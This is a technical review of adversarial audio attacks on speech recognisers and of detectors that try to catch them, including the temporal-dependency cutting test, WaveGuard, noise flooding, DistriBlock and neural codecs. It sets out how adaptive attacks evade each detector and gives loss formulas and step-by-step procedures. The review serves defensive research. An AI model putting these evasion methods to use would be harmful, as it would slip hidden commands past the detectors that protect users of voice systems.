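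Here (x + δ)_k is the first part of the altered recording and t_k is the corresponding part of the target. The attacker can also include several cuts at once. The table gives the detector's AUC for word errors on LibriSpeech. "Random" means the detector or the attacker picks a cut between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Detector cuts at 1/2 | At 2/3 | At 3/4 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
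| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

An attacker who knows that the detector cuts recordings at the halfway point can reduce its AUC from 0.930 to 0.607. Cutting at a random point instead raises the AUC to 0.889. If the attacker has prepared for three cut points, the AUC with a random cut is 0.785.

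In the last column, each cut that the attacker added to the list lowered the AUC when the detector cut at random, down to 0.734 with five cuts. At that level, the detector rates an ordinary clip as more suspicious than an altered one in about a quarter of pairs. These results don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the random version "appears to be robust in all cases". The team instead emphasised the known cuts, where the attack became weaker as the list grew.

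In the last row, preparing the attack for random cuts made almost no difference against a detector that uses them. This is surprising because such preparation should help, much as training on random rooms helps an attack survive playback. The paper doesn't say whether the attack drew a new cut at every step or only one for each clip. A single draw would leave the attacker unprepared for most other cuts.

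### A better version of the same attack

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this defence and 12 published defences for images in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. (Carlini had co-written the original attack on DeepSpeech.) They thought that the combination attack was nearly right but that something must have gone wrong in running it. The attack had no limit on the perturbation, so it should have succeeded every time, if only by adding so much noise that the original speech became unrecognisable.

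Tramèr and colleagues suggested two possible causes. One was that a single constant controlled the weight of both losses. The other was the complexity of the original attack code, which tightens the limit on the perturbation as soon as the recogniser produces the target. They couldn't check either because Yang's team hadn't released its attack code. Their own attack worked without separate weights, so the first cause seems unlikely.

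They attacked the random version of the detector, which they considered the hardest, in the following way:

1. Transcribe the whole altered recording and its first 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. For each part, count the letters in its current transcript and take the same number of letters from the start of the target. This is what the part should say.
3. Adjust the audio to lower the loss of the full target on the whole recording and the loss of each shortened target on its part.
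4. When every transcript matches its target exactly, tighten the limit on the perturbation and continue.

In the second step, the target stays the same throughout. The detector compares each part with the whole, but the attack doesn't push each part towards the current transcript of the whole, because that transcript is wrong for most of the attack and the losses would conflict.

The attack produced the target sentence and fooled the detector every time. Preparing for three cuts was enough, because the recordings also fooled the detector at cuts in between. The perturbation's largest change to any sample rose from a median of 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 values, an increase of 12%, or about 1 decibel. Carlini and Wagner needed about 15 decibels more to survive MP3 compression.

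Tramèr and colleagues don't report an AUC, but their result suggests it could fall below 0.5. An altered clip that passes with an exact match has an error rate of zero, while ordinary clips, such as the one about the rats, often have a higher rate. The detector would then score altered clips as less suspicious than ordinary speech. *WaveGuard*, a 2021 paper on another detector, accordingly describes the method as ineffective.

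### Making the recogniser rely less on distant sound

The detector is based on the assumption that an attack on the whole recording depends on sound that the cut removes. In *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (2020), Liu and Ditzler tried to remove this dependence without tailoring the attack to any particular cut.

DeepSpeech has two recurrent layers, one that processes the recording from start to end and one that processes it from end to start. The backward layer carries information from later frames to earlier ones, so when the detector removes the end of the recording, that layer's states in the remaining part change too. This has fairly little effect on how ordinary speech is transcribed, but it often disrupts a finely tuned perturbation.

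In simplified form, each gate of the backward layer computes

gate = ζ(W·x_t + U·h)

where x_t is the input at frame t, h is the state carried back from later frames, W and U are fixed weights, and ζ keeps the result within a range. Liu and Ditzler add the following penalty to the attacker's loss, summed over all gates and frames:

‖U·h‖² − ‖W·x_t‖²

The penalty is lower when the carried state contributes less and the current input contributes more. The transcript of each moment should then depend mainly on the sound at that moment, which remains when the detector cuts the recording at a later point.

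A constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the usual loss and the penalty, and a smaller value favours the penalty. The printed formula for this balance can't be right, however. With Φ₁ for the usual loss and Φ₂ for the penalty, it is

α·Φ₁/(Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α)·Φ₂/(Φ₁ + Φ₂)

At α = 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every recording, so there would be nothing to optimise. The paper still reports successful attacks at that setting. The software may have treated the denominators as fixed numbers, which would give the attack something to optimise.

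The paper's examples show the effect clearly. Both attacks in the table make DeepSpeech transcribe the full recording as "hello google please cancel my medical appointment":

| Part kept | Transcript with the penalty | Transcript with Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | helgole plea | hte |
| 50% | helo google please cancel m | strage inlee |
| 70% | helo google please cancel my medicalpon | srig gonlile o ca ask ym |
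| 95% | hello google please cancel my medical appointme | elli google pleas i caace hy memalunt |

Removing the last 5% of a recording made with Carlini and Wagner's attack garbles even the first word of the transcript, but with the penalty, the transcript only gets shorter.

On 100 Common Voice clips, with α at 0.1 and the cut at one half, the detector's AUC was 0.662 using the word error rate and 0.622 using the character error rate. Liu and Ditzler compare these with the 0.936 and 0.916 that Yang's team reported for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but they did not repeat those measurements. The word error rate probably detects more because it penalises small spelling mistakes heavily. At 50% in the table, two of five words are wrong, but only two letters are missing or extra.

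The attack is less precise than the one by Tramèr and colleagues. Its transcripts had an average word error rate of 21% against the target, compared with 13% without the penalty. The perturbation was also louder. The paper gives −30 dB for the new attack and −45 dB for Carlini and Wagner's, which would make the new perturbation's amplitude more than five times as large. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of −31 dB, with −45 dB at the quiet end of their range, and Yang and colleagues measured −36 dB for that attack on Common Voice.

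Liu and Ditzler point out that Yang's team never tried removing the beginning of a recording, which would disturb the forward layer instead. Liu and Ditzler's penalty covers only the backward layer, so a detector that keeps the last half might catch their recordings more often, but they don't report such a test. An attacker could respond by adding the same penalty for the forward layer.

### Keeping the noise in proportion to the speech

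Another attack from 2020 limits the perturbation separately for each audio sample. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, require that

|δ_i / x_i| < B

where x_i is the original value of sample i and δ_i the change to it. They set B to 0.2. A sample with a value of 10,000 may then change by up to 2,000, a sample of 50 by up to 10, and a silent sample not at all. At each step, the attacker follows the gradient of the CTC loss and cuts back any change that exceeds its limit, until the recogniser writes the target. The method, called proportional clipping, keeps noise out of the pauses without the masking calculations that Qin's team used.

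Recordings made this way produced very consistent transcripts. One was transcribed as "transfer to bob ten dollars", and its first half as "transfer to bob". Another was transcribed as "please delete the last transaction record", and its first half as "please delete the last". Both have an error rate of zero, lower than that of the ordinary clip about the rats.

The next table shows how well the detector found such recordings. The last column shows its results on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

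| Part kept | Proportional clipping, word errors | Proportional clipping, character errors | Proportional clipping, common prefix | Carlini and Wagner, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.930 |
| 2/3 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| 3/4 | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.835 | 0.933 |
| 4/5 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.955 |
| 5/6 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.766 | 0.941 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the detector's AUCs against their attack as mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Nine of the 15 fall in that range, but a defender could choose the settings that work best. When the recording was cut at two thirds and the transcripts were compared by longest common prefix, the detector's AUC was 0.885, higher than the 0.826 that Yang's team reported for Carlini and Wagner's attack at the same setting. The attack defeats the detector when the recording is cut at one half, as Yang's team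 did most often, but not at every setting.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from proportional clipping. The figures in the last column are identical to those Yang's team published for DeepSpeech, but Zhang and colleagues attacked a different recogniser, Wav2letter+, which has 17 convolutional layers and no recurrent ones. A convolutional layer combines only nearby frames, so each letter depends on a limited stretch of sound. Removing the second half of a recording should therefore affect only the remaining letters near the cut.

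Carlini and Wagner's attack might therefore also pass the test on Wav2letter+. The paper reports lower average error rates for its own attack than for theirs, but doesn't make clear whether both attacks ran on the same recogniser. AUCs for both attacks on Wav2letter+ would show whether the test detects one better than the other.

Yang and colleagues use "temporal dependency" to mean agreement between transcripts, while Zhang and colleagues measure it by how closely the altered waveform follows the original. Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.990 to 0.999 for their own attack and 0.916 to 0.926 for Carlini and Wagner's. But a waveform can follow the original closely and still produce a different transcript when cut in half. Proportional clipping doesn't directly optimise for consistent transcripts, which is another reason to suspect that the recogniser mattered.

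The method's advantage is clearer in listening tests. None of the 20 volunteers heard the target sentence in either attack's recordings. With proportional clipping, 65% noticed nothing abnormal in the recordings made from one original clip and 70% in those made from the other, compared with 45% and 60% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Confining the noise to loud passages or to frequencies above 3,500 Hz raised the figures to between 75% and 90%.

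### Attacks without a target sentence

An untargeted attack doesn't aim for a particular sentence, so it doesn't need to coordinate changes across the recording. Kenansville, for example, deletes faint parts of the signal. If this makes the recogniser transcribe an early word wrongly, the recogniser may make the same error when given only the first half of the recording.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the detector on Google's speech service with 266 altered clips and 534 ordinary ones from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. They cut each clip in half and compared word errors. The detector's AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. They had altered the entire recording to disrupt its temporal dependency as much as possible, which should have made detection easier, and they hadn't designed the attack to evade the detector.

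For about 20% of the altered clips, Google returned no text for either the whole recording or the half. Two empty transcripts are identical, so the error rate between them was zero. Abdullah and colleagues excluded these clips because they would have biased the result in the attack's favour. With them included, the AUC would have been at most 0.52. An operator could treat an empty transcript as suspicious, though silence or heavy noise can also cause one.

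The temporal-dependency test did better against the Kenansville attack in a larger comparison, but its results were still modest. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) propose a different detector and use the temporal-dependency test as a baseline. Their comparison covers seven recognisers, with three network designs and four languages among them. For each attack, they used 100 altered and 100 ordinary clips of up to five seconds.

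| Attack | Goal | Average AUC | Range over the seven recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Chosen sentence | 0.95 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| The same with auditory masking | Chosen sentence | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Kenansville | Any wrong transcript | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| Gradient attack | Any wrong transcript | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Genetic attack | Any wrong transcript | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.60 |

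The results on targeted attacks support the original claim well. They cover recognisers and languages that Yang's team didn't test, and hiding the noise under the speech didn't help the attacker. However, none of these attacks was adaptive.

The untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The gradient attack made nearly every word wrong, with word error rates of 90% to 126%, but the average detection AUC was only 0.74. The genetic attack changed much less of the text, with word error rates of 18% to 44%, so many words were the same in both transcripts.

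Pizarro and colleagues also tested the detector at fixed thresholds, aiming to limit false alarms to 1% of ordinary clips while catching at least half of the attacks. In the tests with targeted attacks, the detector wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary clips on average, and the reported accuracy implies that it caught about 76% of the altered ones. In the tests with untargeted attacks, it wrongly flagged 52% of ordinary clips, which would make it nearly unusable at that setting.

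The test also works less well when the recogniser is less accurate. The lowest AUC on Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.86, came from an Italian recogniser that got 16% of words wrong on ordinary speech. When the team added background noise to the ordinary clips, the recogniser's word error rate rose to 32% and the AUC fell to 0.82. A recogniser that makes many mistakes is more likely to transcribe the half differently from the whole, which makes ordinary clips resemble attacks.

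### What a random cut still buys

A random cut helps most against an attacker who has prepared for only one cut. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised the AUC from about 0.61 to 0.89. It also adds some work for an attacker who prepares properly. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues processes the whole recording and three parts at every step, which is 2.5 times as much audio as an attack on the whole recording alone. To pass the random version, it needs only this extra processing and about 12% more noise.

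The other attacks don't use the cut, so the defender gains less by hiding it. Liu and Ditzler's penalty contains no k. For most cuts between 30% and 95% of the recording, their attack produced lower error rates than Carlini and Wagner's, although the paper gives an AUC only for one half. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed cuts. The detector did better at some of these than at one half, so a random cut would probably catch more of their recordings than always cutting at one half. There is no reason to expect a random cut to help much against Kenansville.

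Random cuts can also leave too little speech for a reliable error rate. If the detector keeps 20% of a four-second recording, it has 0.8 seconds to transcribe. That may contain one or two words, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 100% or 50%. Liu and Ditzler started at 30% because the part had to be long enough to produce a transcript. A defender could keep only longer parts, but the attacker would then have fewer cuts to prepare for.

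### Would it work on Whisper?

No test of this detector on Whisper appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from the two transformer recognisers in the comparison by Pizarro and colleagues. Like Whisper, these recognisers have an encoder and a decoder that can draw on all parts of a recording. The detector's AUC on Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.98 for both. But they were trained on much less speech than Whisper, and the tests included no adaptive attack on this detector.

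Cutting recordings short could cause false alarms on Whisper. *Simul-Whisper* (2024), which adapts the model to live transcription, reports that Whisper becomes unreliable when a piece of audio ends mid-word. The errors can then accumulate and affect the whole sentence. A detector that cuts ordinary recordings at arbitrary points would create these mid-word endings.

*Simul-Whisper* checks whether the audio ends in an incomplete word and, if so, discards the last token. The detector could do the same before comparing transcripts. In the example about the rats, it would drop "raps", and the remaining five words would match. This might reduce false alarms without hiding many attacks, since an attack usually garbles more than the last word of the half.

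Some attacks on Whisper should evade this check without any adaptation. The muting sound that Raina and colleagues designed comes before the speech, so the first half of the recording still contains it. Whisper would probably transcribe nothing from either the half or the whole recording, so the two transcripts would match. Removing the first second instead would cut out the 0.64-second sound, and the speech should then appear in the transcript. An attacker who expected this could place the sound elsewhere or repeat it, but would first have to make it work in the middle of speech.

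## What other tests expose adversarial audio?

A detector can also compare a recording's transcripts before and after processing the audio, compare the transcripts from several recognisers, or measure how uncertain one recogniser is. These methods work well against targeted attacks that were not designed to evade them, but researchers have tested only some of them against adaptive attacks.

### Processing the recording

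In the paper that introduced the cutting test, Yang and colleagues also tried three simple ways to destroy a perturbation. Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of a short stretch around it. Downsampling halves the number of samples per second and then estimates the missing ones.

All three worked against attackers who hadn't prepared for them. The genetic attack's success rate on one-word commands fell from 84% to 2–3%, and Kaldi recognised only 4–8% of the CommanderSong commands. The speaker's own words were harder to recover. On LibriSpeech clips altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, processing cut the word error rate to 28–40% of its previous value, but on Common Voice only to about 75%. Downsampling nearly quadrupled the error rate on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings.

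Yang and colleagues then included the processing in the optimisation when they attacked DeepSpeech. Before this change, the perturbation's mean loudness on LibriSpeech was −36.06 dB, so its peak was 1.6% of the recording's.

| Processing | Success on LibriSpeech | Success on Common Voice | Loudness on LibriSpeech | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 98% | 100% | −11.02 dB | 28% |
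| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.42 dB | 8.5% |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.58 dB | 6.6% |

The attack on quantisation succeeded nearly every time, but listeners could easily hear the perturbation. Much of the loudness probably comes from multiplying the perturbation by 256, apparently so that each sample moves by a whole number of rounding steps and the change survives intact. A much smaller change can be enough if the attacker looks for samples near the halfway point between two rounding levels. For example, a sample of 1,140 rounds to 1,024, but adding 13 takes it past the halfway point at 1,152, so it rounds to 1,280, a change of 256.

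### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses processing to detect attacks rather than to recover the speaker's words. It transcribes a recording before and after processing, counts the character edits between the two transcripts, and divides by the length of the longer one. If the result exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribes an altered clip as "browse to evil dot com". After one kind of processing, the transcript becomes "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", which is almost exactly what the speaker said.

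The team tested five kinds of processing. Three were downsampling, quantisation to 6 bits, and a filter that weakens very low and high frequencies. The other two reduce the recording to a compact description and rebuild the sound from it:

- Mel inversion keeps only the strength of 80 frequency bands over time. It discards the phase, which is the position of each wave in its cycle, and has to estimate it again when rebuilding the sound.
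- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by 20 coefficients that roughly capture the shape of the vocal tract. It then passes random noise through a filter with those coefficients.

Either process should remove a perturbation that depends on exact sample values. On 100 Common Voice clips, each of the five methods had an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.93 to 1.00 against the two attacks by Qin's team, including the one designed for playback in a room. The universal perturbation by Neekhara's team was harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. It garbles the speaker's sentence without replacing it, so the two transcripts have more in common.

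Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. With g for the processing, the attack on DeepSpeech lowers the sum of two CTC losses:

L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f(g(x + δ)), t)

Both transcripts should then match the target t and therefore each other. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The attack therefore applies rounding when it computes the transcript but ignores it when it computes the gradient. This method, called a straight-through estimator, failed on Mel inversion and LPC, so the team wrote differentiable approximations of both.

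The table shows the results. Without a detector, the largest change the attack needed to make to a recording averaged 81 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.5% of the recording's peak.

| Processing | Limit set for the attack | Mean largest change | Share of the peak | Exact target after processing | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 500 | 92 | 0.6% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | 1.5% | 81% | 0.11 |
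| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | 2.3% | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 3.4% | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 15% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 3.4% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 18% | 31% | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the altered clips had more consistent transcripts than ordinary speech. Passing the filter took hardly any extra noise. Getting past quantisation took a perturbation of only 1.5% of the peak, even though rounding to 6 bits is coarser than the earlier test's rounding to multiples of 256. This suggests that the earlier attack needed 28% because of how it worked, and that quantisation can be beaten with much less.

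Mel inversion and LPC held up much better. The attacker needed a perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one that fools an undefended DeepSpeech to bring the AUC below 0.5, and it would be plainly audible. These results may still overstate how robust the tests are. With Mel inversion and a limit of 500, only 34% of the attacks produced the target before processing, so the AUC of 0.97 includes many clips an attacker would have discarded. A better approximation of the inversion might also lower the noise required. The cutting test also looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues ran a similar attack more carefully.

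The adaptive attacks were all targeted, so the paper doesn't show how well the detector would work against a universal perturbation designed to evade it. The detector also has to process each clip and transcribe it a second time. Mel inversion took 0.57 seconds per clip on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech.

### Adding noise

If adversarial examples are fragile, it should take less noise to change their labels. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured this directly:

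1. Classify the recording.
2. Add random noise of up to 50 steps per sample and classify the recording again.
3. Raise the noise limit by 50 and repeat until the label changes or the limit reaches a maximum.
4. If the limit at which the label changed is below a threshold, raise an alarm.

They ran the procedure with noise across all frequencies and in four separate bands, then trained a classifier on the five scores. The data came from the genetic attack by Alzantot's team on one-word commands. On 856 altered and 900 ordinary clips, the detector caught 93.5% of the attacks, and 91.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 71 false alarms, or 8% of the ordinary clips. Using only the noise across all frequencies worked almost as well, catching 93.1% of the attacks with 89.8% of alarms correct.

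Rajaratnam and Kalita did not test noise flooding against an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that one might succeed, and Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant recordings also suggest that it could. Noise flooding also does worse on sentences. In Pizarro and colleagues' comparison across seven recognisers, its average AUC against the genetic attack was only 0.59, even though Rajaratnam and Kalita had developed it against that attack.

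### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a detector on DiffWave, a diffusion model for sound. The detector adds a little noise to the recording, lets DiffWave remove it, and compares the transcripts before and after. The hope is that DiffWave removes the perturbation together with the noise. (AudioPure uses a diffusion model in the same way to clean recordings.)

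The amount of noise depends on the number of steps n:

x_n = √ᾱ_n · x + √(1 − ᾱ_n) · ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_n is close to 1 for small n and falls with each step. In DiffWave's schedule, 1 − ᾱ_n is about 0.0003 after two steps. If samples run from −1 to 1, the noise added in those two steps has a standard deviation of about 0.017, or 570 on the 16-bit scale, which is well above the largest change in many of Carlini and Wagner's examples.

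Two steps were enough to stop DeepSpeech from transcribing the attacker's exact sentence for any of 900 altered Common Voice clips. But they also lowered its character accuracy on ordinary speech, from 86% to 65% for sentences of six to seven seconds.

This damage explains the detector's main weakness, which is that it flags many ordinary clips. Kühne and colleagues used a tenth of their 1,800 clips to choose the settings and the rest to test them. The detector caught 94% to 98% of the altered clips, depending on their length, but also flagged 19% to 24% of the ordinary ones. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.92. WaveGuard's simpler processing reached at least 0.99 against the same type of attack, though on other clips and with other targets, so the extra network doesn't appear to have helped. Kühne and colleagues don't report testing their detector against an adaptive attack.

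### Comparing several recognisers

The operator can also leave the recording unchanged and compare transcripts from different recognisers. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, took the idea from safety-critical software, where independently written programs do the same job and any disagreement reveals a fault. Their detector, MVP-EARS, protects one version of DeepSpeech by comparing its transcripts with those from the next version of DeepSpeech and from Google's and Amazon's speech services.

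In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". DeepSpeech, the attacked model, transcribes this as "A sight for sore eyes", its successor transcribes it as "I wish you live", and both commercial services transcribe it correctly.

The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" don't count as a disagreement. It then scores how similar DeepSpeech's transcript is to each of the other three, from 0 to 1, and a classifier uses these scores to label the audio as adversarial or benign.

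Zeng and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,400 ordinary LibriSpeech clips and 2,400 altered ones. Three quarters of the altered clips came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the rest from the black-box attack by Taori's team. The classifier was right on 99.88% of clips and raised false alarms on 0.04% of the ordinary ones. With only one extra recogniser, its accuracy was 98.9% to 99.7%. It reached 99.6% even when that recogniser was the other version of DeepSpeech, which has the same architecture.

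However, detection is less reliable when the extra recogniser is less accurate. With Kaldi as the only extra recogniser, detection accuracy fell below 80%, because Kaldi also made mistakes on ordinary speech. Good recognisers mostly agree on LibriSpeech's clearly read audiobooks, but noisy rooms or unfamiliar accents would probably cause more disagreements and therefore more false alarms.

An attack evades this method only if it transfers well enough to make both recognisers write the same sentence, or nearly the same. If they write different wrong sentences, they still disagree. The high error rates that untargeted attacks cause on models they weren't made on therefore don't show that the detector would miss them.

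Zeng and colleagues tried to make recordings that fool two recognisers by running one attack after another, but no recording fooled both. This is a weak test, because the second attack can undo the first. An attacker with the gradients of both models could optimise for both at once, much as Tramèr's team optimised for several parts of a recording. Raina and colleagues' jointly trained sound muted two Whisper models, and two empty transcripts would match, so comparing them would not expose the attack. But the sound never muted a third model, so adding a recogniser that the attacker doesn't know about may still help.

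To prepare for future attacks, Zeng and colleagues also trained the detector on hypothetical recordings that fool several recognisers. They gave each one the high similarity scores of ordinary speech for the recognisers it was supposed to fool, and the low scores of an attack for the others. This covers attacks that fool some of the recognisers, but if all of them output the attacker's sentence, comparing their transcripts can't reveal the attack.

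### Measuring uncertainty

The transcript shows the text the recogniser rated most probable but omits its margin over the alternatives. An attack may give the target sentence only a small margin, which a detector can look for in the recogniser's probabilities.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, can be used to measure uncertainty. Engineers normally use it only during training. If they leave it on afterwards and transcribe a recording several times, the transcripts vary, and a large variation suggests uncertainty. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) reports that simple classifiers can use this uncertainty to detect a wide range of attacks. The paper also extends Carlini and Wagner's attack to survive dropout. A recording that survives dropout may still be detected, because its transcripts can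 vary more than those of ordinary speech even if most of them match the attacker's target.

Pizarro and colleagues' detector, DistriBlock, needs only one transcription. At each step, the recogniser assigns a probability p(i) to every token i in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely it spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ_i p(i)·log p(i)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "stop", "shop" and "top". With natural logarithms:

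| Case | "stop" | "shop" | "top" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| All equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The confident and unsure recognisers both output "stop", so comparing their transcripts would not distinguish them, but the unsure one's entropy is more than twice as high.

DistriBlock also records the highest, lowest and median probability at each step, and two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. It then summarises each quantity over the whole recording, for instance by taking its mean. The mean of the median probability worked best overall, and mean entropy was about as good. In the example, the median rises from 0.05 in the confident case to 0.30 in the unsure one. The measures of change between steps were less useful, although they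 come closest to measuring temporal consistency.

The simplest version of the detector fits a bell curve to the scores of ordinary recordings and flags any new recording whose score is too improbable, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. Another version trains a small neural network on all the scores of 80 altered and 80 ordinary clips. Either version adds about 20 milliseconds per clip.

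The next table gives the average AUCs over the seven recognisers.

| Attack | Noise flooding | DistriBlock, bell curve | DistriBlock, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same with auditory masking | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kenansville | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Untargeted gradient attack | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic attack | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

On average, DistriBlock did better than the temporal-dependency test against every attack. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, as they were with that test. At the thresholds chosen for those attacks, the bell-curve detector wrongly flagged 49% of ordinary clips, and the neural network wrongly flagged 15%.

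### An adaptive attack on DistriBlock

Pizarro and colleagues defeated their own detector, DistriBlock, by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss for the distance between the recording's score and the average score of ordinary speech. They started from finished adversarial examples and optimised them for another 1,000 steps. The average accuracy of the different versions of DistriBlock fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The recogniser still transcribed the recordings as the attacker's target text almost every time.

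The new perturbations were much louder. In the version aimed at the bell curve, their peaks averaged 12% to 59% of the recording's peak, depending on the recogniser, compared with at most 2.7% before. Other settings produced quieter perturbations, but DistriBlock detected most of the recordings that contained them.

The team therefore added a second test, which removes frequencies above 7,000 Hz, applies a noise-reduction program, and compares the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. The added test restored the average accuracy to between 88% and 97%. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that an attack either fails against DistriBlock or is noisy enough for the filter to expose it.

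That conclusion holds for the attacks they tried, but their loss included only the first test. An attacker who knew about both could add the transcript of the filtered recording to the loss. In the WaveGuard tests, getting past a filter this way raised the largest change only from 81 to 92. Noise reduction may be harder to get past than that filter, but only an attack on both tests at once would show how well they protect together.

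### Neural codecs and Whisper

The detectors described so far ran on recognisers such as DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0, not on Whisper. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested a newer form of processing on Whisper's base model. They used it to reduce transcription errors rather than to detect attacks, but the results also matter for detectors that compare transcripts before and after processing.

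A neural codec compresses sound by turning it into lists of numbers and replacing each list with the nearest entry in a learned table, called a codebook. A second codebook encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the error left by the second, and so on. To use single numbers instead of lists, suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The first replaces 7.3 with 5, leaving an error of 2.3, which the second replaces with 2. The codec therefore represents 7.3 as 5 + 2, or 7. If an attacker changes 7.3 to 7.4, the result is still 7, so the change disappears. A third codebook with finer steps would preserve more of both the speech and the attack.

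Prescott and colleagues used untargeted attacks on LibriSpeech. When no sample could change by more than 0.1% of the largest possible value, an attack that ignored the codec raised Whisper's word error rate from 5% to 38%. Passing the attacked recordings through one of three neural codecs lowered the rate to between 9% and 11%, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus lowered it only to about 19%. The neural codecs worked best with a moderate number of codebooks, since too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack.

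The team then included the codec in the attack. Choosing the nearest entry causes the same problem as rounding, so they first tried a straight-through estimator. The error rate was only about 7% with each neural codec, lower than when the attack ignored the codec, even though the limit was five times as high. This suggests that the optimisation failed rather than that the codecs are a strong defence.

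A second attack replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries, giving nearer ones more weight. The weights gradually shifted towards the nearest entry during optimisation, so the approximation came closer to the real codec. This attack generally caused far more errors, and the advantage of a moderate number of codebooks largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune it for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

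The neural codecs thus protected Whisper well against attacks made without them, but much less well against an attack that used a suitable gradient. A detector that used a codec would probably have the same weakness, since a perturbation that survives the codec can produce similar transcripts with and without it. Prescott and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. Those may be harder to carry through a codec, because both transcripts would have to contain the attacker's sentence.

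## Does comparing neighbouring frames expose an adversarial video?

Comparing neighbouring frames exposes most attacks that alter each frame independently. There is much less evidence on whether it exposes perturbations that stay consistent from one frame to the next, which attackers already know how to make.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built a detector on temporal consistency, the agreement between a model's outputs on neighbouring frames. To check a frame, it takes an earlier frame of the same clip and does the following:

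1. Estimate the optical flow from the earlier frame to the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow.
3. Move the pixels of the earlier frame along the noisy flow, which gives a "pseudo frame", a prediction of the current frame.
4. Run the model on the current frame and on the pseudo frame.
5. Score how well the two outputs agree, and raise an alarm if they agree too little.

If a car moves 12 pixels to the right between the two frames, the third step moves it 12 pixels to the right in the earlier frame. The car should then be in the same place in both frames.

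The pseudo frame takes all its pixels from the earlier frame, so it doesn't contain the current frame's perturbation. If the earlier frame is also perturbed, the random noise moves neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts, which should break up a fine pattern. The method needs no training, and it can repeat the comparison with several earlier frames.

### Measuring agreement

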